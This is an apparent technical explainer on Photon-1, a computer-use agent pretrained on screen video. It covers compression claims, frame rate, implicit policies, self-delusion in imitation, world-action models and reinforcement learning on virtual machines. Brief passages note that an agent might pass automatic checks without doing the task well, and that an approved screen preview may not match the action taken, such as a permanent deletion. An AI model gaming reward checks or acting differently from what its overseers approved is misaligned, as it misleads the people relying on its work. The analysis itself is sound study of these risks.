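Induction Labs reports over 100 times better compression than existing representations from multimodal models (which process images as well as text) and from optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in images. The figure could refer to either tokens or bytes, which would give very different ratios.

The claimed improvement of Photon-1's encoding over vision-language models can't plausibly refer to token count. Standard Intelligence says those models use a million tokens for one minute of screen video at 30 frames per second. That is about 556 tokens for each of the 1,800 frames, while Photon-1 uses 960, or about 1.7 times as many.

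The claim is plausible if size is measured in bytes. Most multimodal models represent each image token as a long vector of precise numbers, without rounding it to a short list of values. Suppose a compact encoder represents a screen with 100 vectors of 1,280 numbers each and stores each number in 16 bits. The total is 256,000 bytes, about 115 times Photon-1's 2.2 kilobytes, even though the compact encoder uses only about a tenth as many tokens. The comparison with OCR must also refer to vectors inside an OCR model, because the text such a model produces would be only a few kilobytes.

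A hundredfold saving in bytes is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because those vectors aren't designed to save storage and much of their precision is probably unnecessary. Ordinary video files are a tougher standard. Standard Intelligence's cluster has 30 petabytes for 90 million hours of video, or about 93 kilobytes per second. If that footage runs at 30 frames per second, each frame takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with Photon-1's 2.2. This comparison slightly favors ordinary video, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart have more in common than frames a second apart, but Photon-1's advantage over standard video compression is still far less than a hundredfold.

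The number of bytes also has little effect on the compute needed for training. A transformer does roughly the same work for each token regardless of how many bits it contains, and Photon-1 has to process all 960 tokens for every frame. FSQ helps by providing a clear target for prediction, because each token is one of a finite set of possibilities.

### A different kind of encoder

Standard Intelligence also advertises a hundredfold gain, but explicitly in tokens. It says FDM-1's encoder is 100 times more token-efficient than OpenAI's and 50 times more than the previous best. The encoder fits 1 hour and 40 minutes of video at 30 frames per second into a million tokens, or five to six tokens per frame.

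The company trained this encoder with a "masked compression" objective, which it likens to V-JEPA, a technique in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. To check what information survives the compression, it measured how well other networks could use the encoder's output to transcribe random text, rebuild frames and infer actions. On transcription, the encoder learned about 100 times faster than a basic image transformer. These figures come from the company itself, but the transcription test directly measures whether text remains legible.

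The table compares the three approaches. All figures except the frame rates and FDM-1's durations are calculated from the numbers above, with 32K taken as 32,768 tokens for Photon-1 and 32,000 for the others.

| | Photon-1 | FDM-1 | Typical vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Tokens per frame | 960 | 5 to 6 | about 556 |
| Tokens per second of video | 960 | 150 to 170 | about 16,700 |
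| Frames in 32K tokens | 34 | about 6,300 | about 58 |
| Video in 32K tokens | 34 seconds | 3 minutes 30 seconds | about 2 seconds |

FDM-1 therefore receives 30 times as many frames per second as Photon-1 but uses less than a fifth as many tokens. FDM-1 predicts actions and uses the video only as input, so its encoder can discard anything that doesn't help predict them. Photon-1, however, must predict the frame codes as well as take them as input, so it can never learn to predict a detail that its encoder discards, such as a small tick appearing in a checkbox. Photon-1 needs a more detailed code than FDM-1 does, though probably not one 170 times longer.

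### Thirty-four frames at one per second

Induction Labs pretrained Photon-1 with a context of 32K tokens, the most the model can process at once. At 960 tokens per frame, this holds 34 full frames, or about half a minute of video if the frames are evenly spaced. The average recording is more than eight times as long, so a typical tutorial never fits in full. If someone pastes an address they copied a minute earlier, the frames showing the original may no longer be in the context. Keyframe filtering could spread the 34 frames over several minutes of slow work, which would help in this case but make the model's sense of time less reliable.

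Sampling one frame per second also removes much of what people do with a mouse and keyboard. The two presses of a double click usually come within half a second, so the recording shows a closed folder and then an open one. A drag often appears only as an object in its old place and then its new one, which is enough for moving a file but not for drawing a curve or steering an object in a game. Somebody typing 60 words per minute enters about five characters per second, so letters appear in clumps, and a typo corrected between two frames is never recorded.

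Standard Intelligence criticises agents that work from separate screenshots, which it says can't capture scrolling, 3D modelling or gameplay. At one frame per second, Photon-1's training data is closer to a series of screenshots than to continuous video. This matters less for office work, where the result of an action is usually more important than the movement that produced it. Renaming a file, filling in a form and changing a setting all leave a visible result that lasts longer than a second.

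Induction Labs used a low frame rate because each frame takes 960 tokens. With the same encoder at 30 frames per second, 32K tokens would hold just over one second of video, and the pretraining set would grow from 552 billion tokens to more than 16 trillion. At the low frame rate, a single step in the training data can contain several actions, such as opening a menu, choosing a command and confirming it, and the model has to predict their combined result at once.

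## What a model learns by predicting the next frame

Induction Labs' case for Photon-1 depends on what a network has to learn in order to predict the next frame well.

### Next-latent-token prediction

The training objective is next-latent-token prediction. It works like the training of a language model, but with pieces of a compressed image instead of words. If the next frame's 960 tokens are x₁, x₂, …, x₉₆₀, the model's probability for the whole frame is a product:

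p(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ) = p(x₁ | s₁, …, sₜ) · p(x₂ | x₁, s₁, …, sₜ) · … · p(x₉₆₀ | x₁, …, x₉₅₉, s₁, …, sₜ)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given all the earlier frames and the earlier tokens of the same frame. In standard training of this kind, the model receives the real earlier tokens even where its own guesses were wrong. The developer adjusts the model to reduce the sum of −log p over all the real tokens.

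Even a very good model gives the whole correct frame a tiny probability. If it gave each of the 960 correct tokens a probability of 99 percent, the frame's probability would be 0.99⁹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 15,500. But many slightly different codes can stand for what a person would call the same screen, so an 80 percent chance that a dialog box will close is the sum of the probabilities of many codes. To estimate that chance, a developer could have the model generate a hundred next frames and count how many show the box closed.

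Photon-1 generates no pixels during pretraining, according to gmagazine, so a developer needs to turn the codes back into an image only when they want to see the result.

Predicting one token at a time also lets Photon-1 represent different possible next frames without averaging them. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* that a network trained to output a single next state will output the average of all the possible ones. For a dialog box with two buttons, that average would be a faint mixture of the two resulting screens, which never appears in reality. Suppose the codes for those screens first differ at the 300th token. Photon-1 can split its probability between two values at that token, and the value sampled largely determines the remaining 660.

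The logarithm in the training objective pushes these probabilities towards the true frequencies. If one outcome follows 80 percent of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 80 percent has an average error of 0.50. A probability of 50 percent raises the average error to 0.69, and one of 99 percent raises it to 0.93, because the error is then very large whenever the outcome doesn't occur.

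### The implicit policy

Garrido (2026) observed that once a scene contains people or other agents, its future becomes uncertain in a way that depends on the actions they might take. Induction Labs' argument starts from the same point. Let s be the current screen (with any earlier screens that the model receives), s' the next screen and a the person's action. Then

p(s' | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s' | s, a)

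Here π is the human policy, P is the computer's response to the action, and the sum runs over every possible action. Photon-1 is trained only on the left-hand side, but its forecasts can't be accurate unless they reflect both factors on the right.

Suppose a dialog box asks whether to save a document, and 80 percent of people click Save while 20 percent click Cancel. Save closes the document, and Cancel returns to it. An accurate model will predict the closed document with 80 percent probability and the open one with 20 percent. Anyone who knows which screen each button leads to can work out from this prediction how often people click each button.

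Suppose that saving fails 5 percent of the time and produces an error message. The forecast becomes 76 percent for the closed document, 4 percent for the error and 20 percent for the open document. The first two add up to the 80 percent who clicked Save, and dividing 4 by 80 gives the 5 percent failure rate. So the forecast reflects both the person's behaviour and the computer's, but only someone who already knows that the error message comes from clicking Save can separate them. Training scores the model on the three probabilities and never requires it to group them by action.

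The model may well learn the grouping anyway. It has to predict new screens, in countless combinations of programs and documents, and memorised totals help little with these. Learning separately what people tend to click and what buttons tend to do is more efficient. This argument about what large networks learn is plausible but not proven.

There is some independent evidence that video alone teaches a model about human behaviour. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of video without action labels. They then trained a small network on its output to predict what people in kitchen videos would do next. The correct answer was among the network's top five guesses for 39.7 percent of actions, a 44 percent relative improvement on the previous best model. The small network learned from labelled examples, so the result shows that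 the video model's internal representations contain useful information about people's next actions, but it doesn't show that the model can act.

Edwards and colleagues had already turned the same sum into an explicit algorithm. Their network predicts a next state for each of a few latent actions, and how probable each action is. During training, they corrected only the prediction closest to the real next state, so each latent action came to represent a different kind of change. The agent then practiced briefly to match the latent actions to real controls. After a few steps of practice, it performed as well as the expert in simple control problems and the platform game CoinRun. Photon-1 relies on fine-tuning for the matching step.

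### Where the forecast hides the policy

The Save and Cancel example works because each action leads to a different screen. If two actions lead to the same screen, the forecast gives only their combined probability. Suppose 70 percent of people rename a file by pressing F2 and 30 percent by using the menu, and the next sampled frame shows an editable file name in both cases. The forecast gives the editable name a probability of 100 percent, and it would do the same if the proportions were reversed.

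In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019), Yang, Ma and colleagues compared an agent that imitates an expert's states and actions with one that imitates only the changes of state. The gap between the two objectives equals how much the agent and the expert differ in the actions they use to produce the same change. It is zero if only one action can produce each change, but the researchers say that most real tasks are too complex for this. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) proves that the gap approaches zero in deterministic robot tasks. That result is unlikely to apply fully to desktops, which are nearly deterministic but are designed to offer several ways to do the same thing.

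The choice of action doesn't matter for renaming a file, but it matters a lot when the actions differ in ways the screen doesn't show. Moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently both make its icon disappear, and at one frame per second the recording may miss any warning in between. A model can predict the icon's disappearance perfectly without learning which action the person took.

Notifications cause a different problem, because no user action produces them. If a calendar reminder appears at a given point in 10 percent of the recordings, an accurate forecast gives it a 10 percent probability, but the frames don't show that the calendar caused it. When Photon-1 starts to act, it chooses an action to reach the frame it has just predicted. No click produces a reminder, so the model has to learn in later training to wait or carry on with the task.

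Copying text is even harder to learn, because the clipboard is not part of the screen. In the formula, pressing Ctrl+C leads to the same next screen as doing nothing, so the forecast doesn't distinguish between them. Induction Labs' filter for redundant frames may even have deleted the moment when the text was copied. The model can learn that an address from an email often appears later in a form, but not which keystroke copied it. A longer history, like the one Standard Intelligence describes on si.inc, would help Photon-1 connect the email to the form, but it would still have to learn the keystroke from the labelled trajectories.

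The last difficulty is that the recordings rarely state the person's goal. The 80 percent who clicked Save and the 20 percent who clicked Cancel may have wanted different things. Perhaps everyone who had finished working clicked Save, and everyone who had tried to close the document by accident clicked Cancel. The forecast averages over these goals:

p(s' | s) = Σ_g p(g | s) · Σₐ π(a | s, g) · P(s' | s, a)

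An agent that copied the average would click Cancel one time in five, whatever its user wanted. In pretraining, the model has to infer the goal from what the person has done in earlier frames, which often narrows it down. During fine-tuning, the written instruction supplies the goal. Inferring a goal from earlier actions is a sensible way to predict somebody else, but it can go wrong when those actions are the model's own.

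### Predicting an expert and acting like one

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, DeepMind, 2021) showed that even a model that perfectly predicts an expert can make a poor agent. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

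Both facts are correct as predictions. But if the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and still predicts a prize with certainty. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model's random choice is not, so the correct forecast is 50 percent. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, a change made from outside that carries no information about its hidden causes. They write this as do(a). For a hidden fact θ, here the position of the prize, and an outcome o, the two forecasts are:

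- for an expert's action: p(o | a) = Σ_θ p(o | θ, a) · p(θ | a)
- for the model's own action: p(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ p(o | θ, a) · p(θ)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, the probability of θ, which is updated after the action in the first formula but not in the second.

The error can persist even when the model observes the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues built a game with five levers. One lever paid out 75 percent of the time, and the others paid out 25 percent of the time. A simulated expert pulled the best lever with probability 60 percent and each of the others with probability 10 percent. A model that copied the expert, and counted its own pulls as the expert's, tended to repeat its earlier choices. In one run of 20 rounds, it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won five times. It settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs they show. When they treated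 its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers and ended up mostly on the best one in all three.

Losing didn't correct the model because each losing pull still doubled the odds in favour of the wrong lever. An expert is six times as likely to pull a given lever if it is the best one, so the model's own pull counted as six-to-one evidence for that lever over any other. The loss counted only three to one against it.

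*Shaking the foundations* also explains why more recordings of experts don't solve the problem. Even a dataset that contained every possible sequence of events would still come from people who knew something the model doesn't. The researchers propose letting the model act while an expert says, at each step, what they would have done. This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available during training. The researchers left open the problem of what to do when the developer has only recordings.

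People in screen recordings often act on knowledge that the video doesn't show. Someone demonstrating an accounting program already knows which folder contains the invoice and opens it on the first try. A model trained on many such videos may learn that the folder somebody opens usually contains the right file. It would also see few examples of searching, because presenters seldom need to. When it acts as an agent, it could open a folder more or less at random and predict that the invoice will be inside.

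Photon-1 predicts a frame before choosing an action, which may make this worse. The predicted frame works like a goal, and Ortega and colleagues warn that choosing a goal can also create a delusion. Generating an image of an open folder containing the invoice gives the model no information about where the invoice is. If the model then chooses a click to produce that image, it may open whichever folder happened to appear in the prediction.

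Photon-1 receives a real screen after each action, so it can easily tell whether a folder contains the invoice. Ortega and colleagues expect little trouble when observations reveal the hidden facts and the expert's intentions clearly enough. Most office tasks probably come close to this. The risk is greater when the evidence stays hidden. For example, an agent that pastes text may continue as if it had copied the right text earlier, and may discover the mistake only after submitting the form.

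### Learning from its own actions

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) found a similar tendency to repeat early actions in agents that learned only from an expert's recordings. Agents that trained on their own attempts, with access to each attempt's history, appeared able to cope with the hidden information. This suggests that Photon-1's reinforcement learning on virtual machines should help too.

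Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested the remedy in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a small model trained on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for the first ten switches were the same in every game. Those for the last five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. After this training, the model was much too confident that its own attempts would work. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked, and their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

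The success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. Practice had corrected the model's forecasts, but it could not reveal the secret settings. Pretraining on experts still helped a lot, since a model trained only on random play opened the padlock in 0.05 percent of games. Unlike the padlock model, a computer-use agent can often look up what it doesn't know, and reinforcement learning can teach it to do so.

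Douglas and colleagues identified a second way a good predictor can act badly. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses diamonds or hearts each time. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. The best first move is therefore diamonds. But among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, compared with half of those who start with hearts. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with hearts, and a model trained on these games and asked to act like a winner will usually start with hearts too. It avoids a plan it could carry out perfectly because most players in its data who started with diamonds made a mistake later.

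The researchers proved that repeatedly retraining on successful attempts removes this problem and eventually leads to an optimal policy. The proof assumes a finite game with a fixed length and a starting model that gives every action some chance. In an experiment with noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when it moved first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. Their measure of the underlying mismatch did not fall steadily, which is consistent with the proof because the proof shows only that the mismatch vanishes in the limit.

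Training a model on its own actions therefore addresses Ortega's objection, though the evidence comes from tiny models and simple games. For Photon-1, this applies most clearly to the tasks the model practised. Fine-tuning on recorded trajectories alone would not be enough, because another person or program chose those actions. Reinforcement learning can only correct mistakes that the reward detects. If a program checks that a form was submitted but not that the address is right, the training won't teach the agent to stop pasting the wrong text.

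### Three related designs

Photon-1 is one of several recent systems that learn by predicting compressed versions of their data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind built to play Minecraft. V-JEPA 2 uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a network's internal representation of a video instead of the video itself. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes Next-Latent Prediction (NextLat), a method for language models developed at Microsoft Research.

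| | What the model predicts | Where actions enter |
|---|---|---|
| Photon-1 | The discrete tokens of the next frame | After pretraining, as outputs |
| Dreamer 4 | A continuous code for the next frame | In pretraining, as inputs where available; later also as outputs |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations of hidden parts of a video | After pretraining, as inputs to a second predictor |
| NextLat | The next token and the model's own next internal state | In pretraining, with the next token as the "action" |

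Dreamer 4 learns the computer's response P(s' | s, a) as a separate function. It takes the earlier frames and the player's action as input, and predicts the next frame by cleaning up a noisy code in four passes. If a recording has no action labels, a learned placeholder replaces the action. Without the action, the model has to predict a broader distribution of futures, which is the sum over actions in the implicit-policy argument.

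The separation needs few labels. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied actions for only part of it. They scored how closely each version's predictions matched real video, with 0 percent set by a model trained without actions and 100 percent by one trained with all of them. Ten hours of actions gave 53 percent on one standard measure of image similarity and 75 percent on another. A hundred hours gave 85 and 100 percent. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary world, and the model still reached 76 and 80 percent in two other worlds with very different scenery. This is encouraging for Induction Labs because it suggests that a small labelled set can attach actions to what a model learned from unlabelled video.

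To produce an agent, the team added a policy and a network that predicts rewards, then ran reinforcement learning inside the model's own predictions, so the agent never practised in the real game. It obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent of hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, compared with 11 percent for an agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3. Even before reinforcement learning, imitation learning worked better when it started from the video model than from Gemma 3. That counts against the view of Baker and colleagues that video generation gives a model useful representations and nothing more, or at least shows that those representations can be very good. But this version of Dreamer 4 had action labels throughout pretraining, so it isn't a test of learning without them.

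Dreamer 4's design also guards against the kind of delusion Ortega and colleagues described. The task can influence the predicted frames only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the model might learn that asking for a diamond makes one appear. The frame predictor also learned from an even sample of the recordings, without the extra successful clips used to train the policy, because those would have made its predictions too optimistic. Photon-1 has no comparable separation in pretraining, and its tutorials probably show far more success than ordinary computer use does.

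V-JEPA 2 hides parts of a video and trains a network to predict how an encoder would represent them. The encoder learns at the same time, so it could make the task trivial by giving every video the same representation. V-JEPA 2 prevents this by taking the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the prediction error doesn't adjust directly. Predicting representations lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. On a computer screen, though, an unpredictable detail may be the most important one, such as a six-digit login code that the agent has to read. Photon-1 spends some of its training trying to predict such details, but its frame codes are at least supposed to preserve them.

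A JEPA model also handles the Save and Cancel example differently, because existing versions output a single estimate rather than a range of possible futures, as Huang (2026) notes in *VJEPA*. V-JEPA 2 minimises the absolute error, for which the best single guess is the median. If users click Save 80 percent of the time and Cancel 20 percent, the median is the representation of the saved document, and the forecast would give no sign that anyone ever clicks Cancel. Huang proposes a version that predicts a full probability distribution, which would restore the 80/20 split. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, this version has so far been tested only on toy problems.

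V-JEPA 2 chooses actions by planning, so it doesn't need an implicit policy. After pretraining, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings that included the robot's movements. Given an image of the goal, the system considers possible movements, predicts the result of each and picks the one that comes closest. It picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, according to *From Generation to Simulation*, compared with about four minutes for a system that generates pixels. That is still far from the one second per action that Induction Labs originally wanted. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) is closer to Photon-1 because it trains a future predictor and an action network together on top of a frozen encoder. It also tests pretraining the predictor alone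 on video without actions.

NextLat has the most similar name to Photon-1's objective but the least similar purpose. In Photon-1, "latent" refers to the code of a video frame, but in NextLat it refers to the internal state of the language model. NextLat still trains the language model to predict the next word, but it also trains a small extra network to predict the model's next internal state from its current state and the next word. Training adjusts the language model to make this second prediction possible. In Teoh and colleagues' terms, Photon-1's objective is ordinary next-token prediction.

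Their reason for adding the second objective does apply to Photon-1. A transformer can look back at any earlier token in its context, so it doesn't have to keep a compact summary of what has happened. Teoh and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly satisfies both objectives will have such a summary, called a belief state, containing everything from the past that helps predict the future. For a computer-use agent, a good belief state would include the contents of the clipboard. Photon-1 can look back for the copied text while the relevant frame is among the 34 in its pretraining context, but its training does not specifically encourage it to carry that text forward in a summary.

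## Teaching the pretrained model to act

After pretraining, Photon-1 could predict screens but could not receive instructions or press keys. Induction Labs added both abilities through fine-tuning, then trained the model further through practice.

### Fine-tuning on recorded actions

The fine-tuning set had fewer than 35,000 trajectories. Assuming 20 screens per trajectory, that is at most 700,000 screens, or about 0.12 percent of the number in pretraining. Song and colleagues cite $1.45 per task for hand-labelled data. At that rate, the whole set would cost about $51,000, which a small startup could afford.

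Coverage of the release doesn't include the source of the trajectories. In 2025, Induction Labs said it was collecting behaviour data that would soon be larger than any text corpus, so it may have used its own recordings. It could also have recorded another AI agent at work. If that agent was stronger, Photon-1 would have learned some of its skill along with the format, and less of Photon-1's ability would come from the video.

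In pretraining, every token that Photon-1 produced stood for part of a frame, so the model also needed a way to output actions. It uses special computer-use tokens, but their exact format is unclear. For example, one token might begin a click, and the next two might give its horizontal and vertical position. A program outside the model would then read these tokens and pass the click to the operating system.

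It is less clear how Photon-1 learned to understand instructions. It had previously seen text only as images in video, and 35,000 instructions of 30 words each would contain about a million words, far too few to learn English from scratch. Induction Labs could have shown each instruction as an image, which would let the model use any reading ability it had gained from video. If Induction Labs used text tokens instead, the model had to connect them to words it knew only by their appearance, and it might follow familiar requests well but struggle with unusual wording.

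### One step at run time

Photon-1 predicts the next screen before it chooses an action. Take the file-renaming task at the point where the user's file is highlighted. A step would go roughly like this:

1. The encoder compares the current screen with the previous one and produces 960 tokens.
2. Using the instruction and the earlier frames, the model generates the tokens of a predicted next screen, in which the file name has become an editable box.
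3. The model outputs the action tokens for pressing F2.
4. A program presses the key and captures the new screen, and the next step begins.

If s is the current screen (with any earlier ones), g the goal, ŝ the predicted screen and a the action, the model's probability for the whole step is

p(ŝ, a | s, g) = p(ŝ | s, g) · p(a | s, ŝ, g)

The first factor is the forecast from pretraining, but it now also depends on a written goal. The second is an inverse dynamics model that works from a predicted screen instead of a real one. Baker and colleagues found that inverse dynamics needs about 100 times less labelled data than imitation, which may explain why Photon-1 needed so few trajectories. Fine-tuning still has to teach the model which of many likely screens fits the instruction.

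Predicting before acting slows the model down. At an assumed but reasonable speed of 200 tokens per second, generating all 960 tokens one after another would take nearly five seconds per prediction, well above the one second per action that Induction Labs wanted in 2025. Robot developers face the same problem, as LingBot-VA, which generates video before acting, needs about 4.5 seconds per decision, compared with 0.22 seconds for π0.5, which generates the action directly.

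The predictions may also take up space in the context. If every predicted screen is kept alongside the real one, each step uses 1,920 tokens, and the 32K context used in pretraining holds 17 steps instead of 34. Induction Labs could avoid this by deleting each prediction once the real screen arrives.

### Evidence from robots on predicting first

Robotics researchers have studied this choice more openly. They use the term world-action model for a system that predicts both what a robot will see and what it should do. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, built one at Stanford that can work in four ways:

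| Order | How it works |
|---|---|
| Video, then action | Predicts the future video, then chooses actions to match it |
| Action, then video | Chooses actions, then predicts their results |
| Joint | Generates both together, with each influencing the other |
| Decoupled | Generates both, with no exchange between the two predictions |

Photon-1 uses the first order. The order matters because errors in the earlier prediction carry over into the later one. In a perfect model, multiplying the probabilities in either order would give the same joint distribution.

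The Stanford team started from Wan2.2-5B, a general video generator, and trained it further, without action labels, on video of robots and people handling objects. This stage covered about 14,600 hours of source video and took 14 days on 32 NVIDIA B200 processors. The team then added a second network for actions and trained both networks on labelled demonstrations. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several stages, the video-then-action version succeeded 97.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.4 percent without the extra video stage.

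This is encouraging for Induction Labs, because an agent that acts in the same order as Photon-1 improved greatly after an extra stage of training on the right kind of unlabelled video. But that stage also changed the model so that it could no longer use later frames to predict earlier ones, so the additional video may not explain the whole gain. *OpenWAM* also started from a model already trained on a wide range of ordinary video, while Photon-1 was trained from scratch.

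A second experiment tested how well an inverse model can turn unfamiliar predictions into actions. Yu and colleagues adapted the video predictor to four new tasks but left the inverse model unchanged. An inverse model trained only on successful demonstrations had a success rate of 21.5 percent. The team then returned the simulator to selected moments, tried other actions from each one and added the results to the training data, which raised the success rate to 84.0 percent.

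Both of those inverse models received only the current view, the robot's position and the predicted video. An inverse model that also received the instruction and the earlier history reached 47.0 percent. Extra context can apparently hurt when the task changes, perhaps because the model relies on what people usually do next instead of on the predicted video. Photon-1 chooses actions using the full history, so it may have this weakness. But it can't drop the history, because pasting text correctly depends on what somebody copied earlier.

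Induction Labs could copy the Stanford method cheaply. A virtual machine can return to a saved state, so a program could try dozens of clicks and key presses from the same screen and record the result of each. This would also expose the model to actions that tutorial makers seldom take.

*OpenWAM* has another problem that probably affects Photon-1. During training, the action network receives the real future video, but at run time it receives the model's own prediction. If Photon-1 was trained the same way and predicts a menu the program doesn't have, its action network has to choose an action for a change it never saw in training.

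### Whether the agent needs a picture of the future

Predicting frames might help by improving the network during training, or by giving the agent a prediction to use when it acts. If it helped only during training, Photon-1 could skip the prediction at run time and act much faster.

*AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fast-WAM, a robot system, got much of its benefit from modelling video during training. Kim (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a Stanford student project, *Do generated futures help robot policies through representation alignment or explicit conditioning?* Kim found that generated futures helped on the LIBERO tasks because the policy received them as input, and that a policy cut off from them would lose nearly all of the benefit. Where the benefit comes from may well depend on the design of the network.

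*AdaPolicy* goes further and removes future images from training altogether. The robot's policy outputs a chunk of actions, such as the next eight movements, together with an internal state. During training, a second network has to predict the following chunk from that state alone. The first network therefore has to put information about what will happen next into the state. The training error is

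L = L_current + γ · L_next

where γ sets the weight of the second chunk (0.5 or 0.8 in the experiments). The second network is a slowly updated copy of the first, and the error from the next chunk doesn't adjust it directly. Training can reduce that error only by improving the state it receives. The developers discard the copy afterwards, so the robot acts as quickly as before.

Across six real-world tasks, the average success rate rose from 77.0 to 86.3 percent. The rate rose from 36 to 50 percent for threading a shoelace and from 74 to 86 percent for assembling earphones. Each task had only 50 attempts, so a gain of that size on one task could be luck. Over all 300 attempts, the difference is about three standard errors, which is fairly convincing.

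*AdaPolicy* shows that an agent can gain foresight without predicting images, but it needs an action label for every chunk, so Induction Labs couldn't have used it on 575 million unlabelled frames. Induction Labs could, however, add the second chunk to fine-tuning, where the labels exist, and test whether the slow prediction step is still worth keeping.

### Checking the predicted screen

In principle, a developer could turn Photon-1's predicted screen into an image for a person to approve before the agent acts. The predicted tokens use the same code as real frames, so a decoder trained with that code could combine them with the current screen and draw the result. Coverage of Photon-1 mentions no such preview feature. Not every predictive agent allows this, since the robot model *LaWAM*, for example, predicts a compact "latent visual subgoal" that its developers don't intend for people to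 look at. Approving every click would defeat much of the purpose of an agent, so a preview would be more practical for a few risky steps, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Photon-1 predicts the screen before it chooses the action, so the preview would show the intended result, and the action might produce a different one. For example, a person could approve an image in which an old file has disappeared, and the agent could then delete the file permanently instead of moving it to the trash.

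A better preview would predict the chosen action's result, which is the action-then-video order, but this also needs suitable training data. Yu and colleagues tested whether a forward model could identify which of 16 outcomes, all from the same starting point, a given series of actions would produce. The model was right 21.1 percent of the time when trained on demonstrations alone and 71.3 percent when the alternative actions were added, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. Even 71.3 percent would be too low for approving permanent deletions.

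After each action, a program could also compare the predicted screen with the real one and pause the agent if they differ sharply. This would catch many failed clicks, but only after they happened.

### Practice on virtual machines

For reinforcement learning, Photon-1 trained on many Linux virtual machines at once, with five desktop environments: LXQt, Xfce, MATE, GNOME and Plasma. A desktop environment supplies the menus, windows and file manager, so the same task can look different in each. An agent trained on all five is less likely to memorise where a particular menu is. Most office workers use Windows or a Mac, though, and it is unclear how well the training carries over to those systems.

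Coverage doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm. In one common method, the model tries the same task several times and training compares each attempt with the average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and R̄ is the average reward. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

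The earlier stages make that less likely. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At a 20 percent success rate, the chance is 83 percent.

Each machine had a Google account so the agent could use web applications that require a login. This makes practice more realistic but harder to control. A developer can restore a virtual machine to its original state in seconds, but can't take back an email that has been delivered. Files left in an online account can also affect the next attempt. Coverage doesn't describe how Induction Labs reset the accounts or what it stopped the agent from doing with them.

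Reinforcement learning may also change what the predicted screens mean. If the reward adjusts the frame tokens as well as the action tokens, the model can learn to predict whatever helps it choose a good action, even when the real next screen looks different. The predictions would then be less useful to a person checking them. Continuing to train the model on the real screens it meets during practice could counter this. *ECHO* does something similar for agents that type commands into a terminal, training them to predict the terminal's output as well as to earn the usual reward. This requires no extra attempts because the record of each attempt already includes the output.

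### Using a chatbot for knowledge

Photon-1's virtual machines included a ChatGPT clone that the model could query without limit. The model used it for drafting and factual questions, which Induction Labs attributes to behavior learned from people in the videos. This is plausible, because screen recordings can show people typing a question into a chatbot and copying the answer into a document. The fine-tuning trajectories might also have included examples, in which case the videos would be only part of the explanation.

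The behaviour suggests that Photon-1 lacks much of a language model's knowledge and writing ability. This is to be expected from its training, because tutorials show people using a spreadsheet far more often than they explain tax law. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, so asking a chatbot became a good strategy for questions the model couldn't answer alone.

People also look things up, and an agent that knows when to look something up can be more useful than one that guesses. But an agent that knows little about a subject will have trouble noticing a wrong answer. Its queries may also send private information from the user's screen to another company's service. And a user whose employer blocks chatbots would get a noticeably weaker agent than the one Induction Labs tested.

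Automatic checks are also a poor way to judge a draft. A program can confirm that a document exists and mentions the right names, but it can't easily measure whether a letter is persuasive. Photon-1 may have learned to produce documents that pass these checks without learning to prompt the chatbot for improvements.

### What each stage contributed

Pretraining on video probably taught Photon-1 how screens change and how people usually work through a task. Fine-tuning connected that knowledge to instructions and controls, and reinforcement learning made the agent more reliable and taught it to use the chatbot. This division is an inference from how the stages work. Coverage of the release doesn't include computer-use scores for each stage, so nobody outside the company can say how much each one added.

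An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what it contributed. Five would settle most of the uncertainty:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Training with and without video pretraining | The value of the unlabelled recordings |
| Scores before and after reinforcement learning | The value of practice |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000, 10,000 and 35,000 trajectories | How far video reduces the need for labels |
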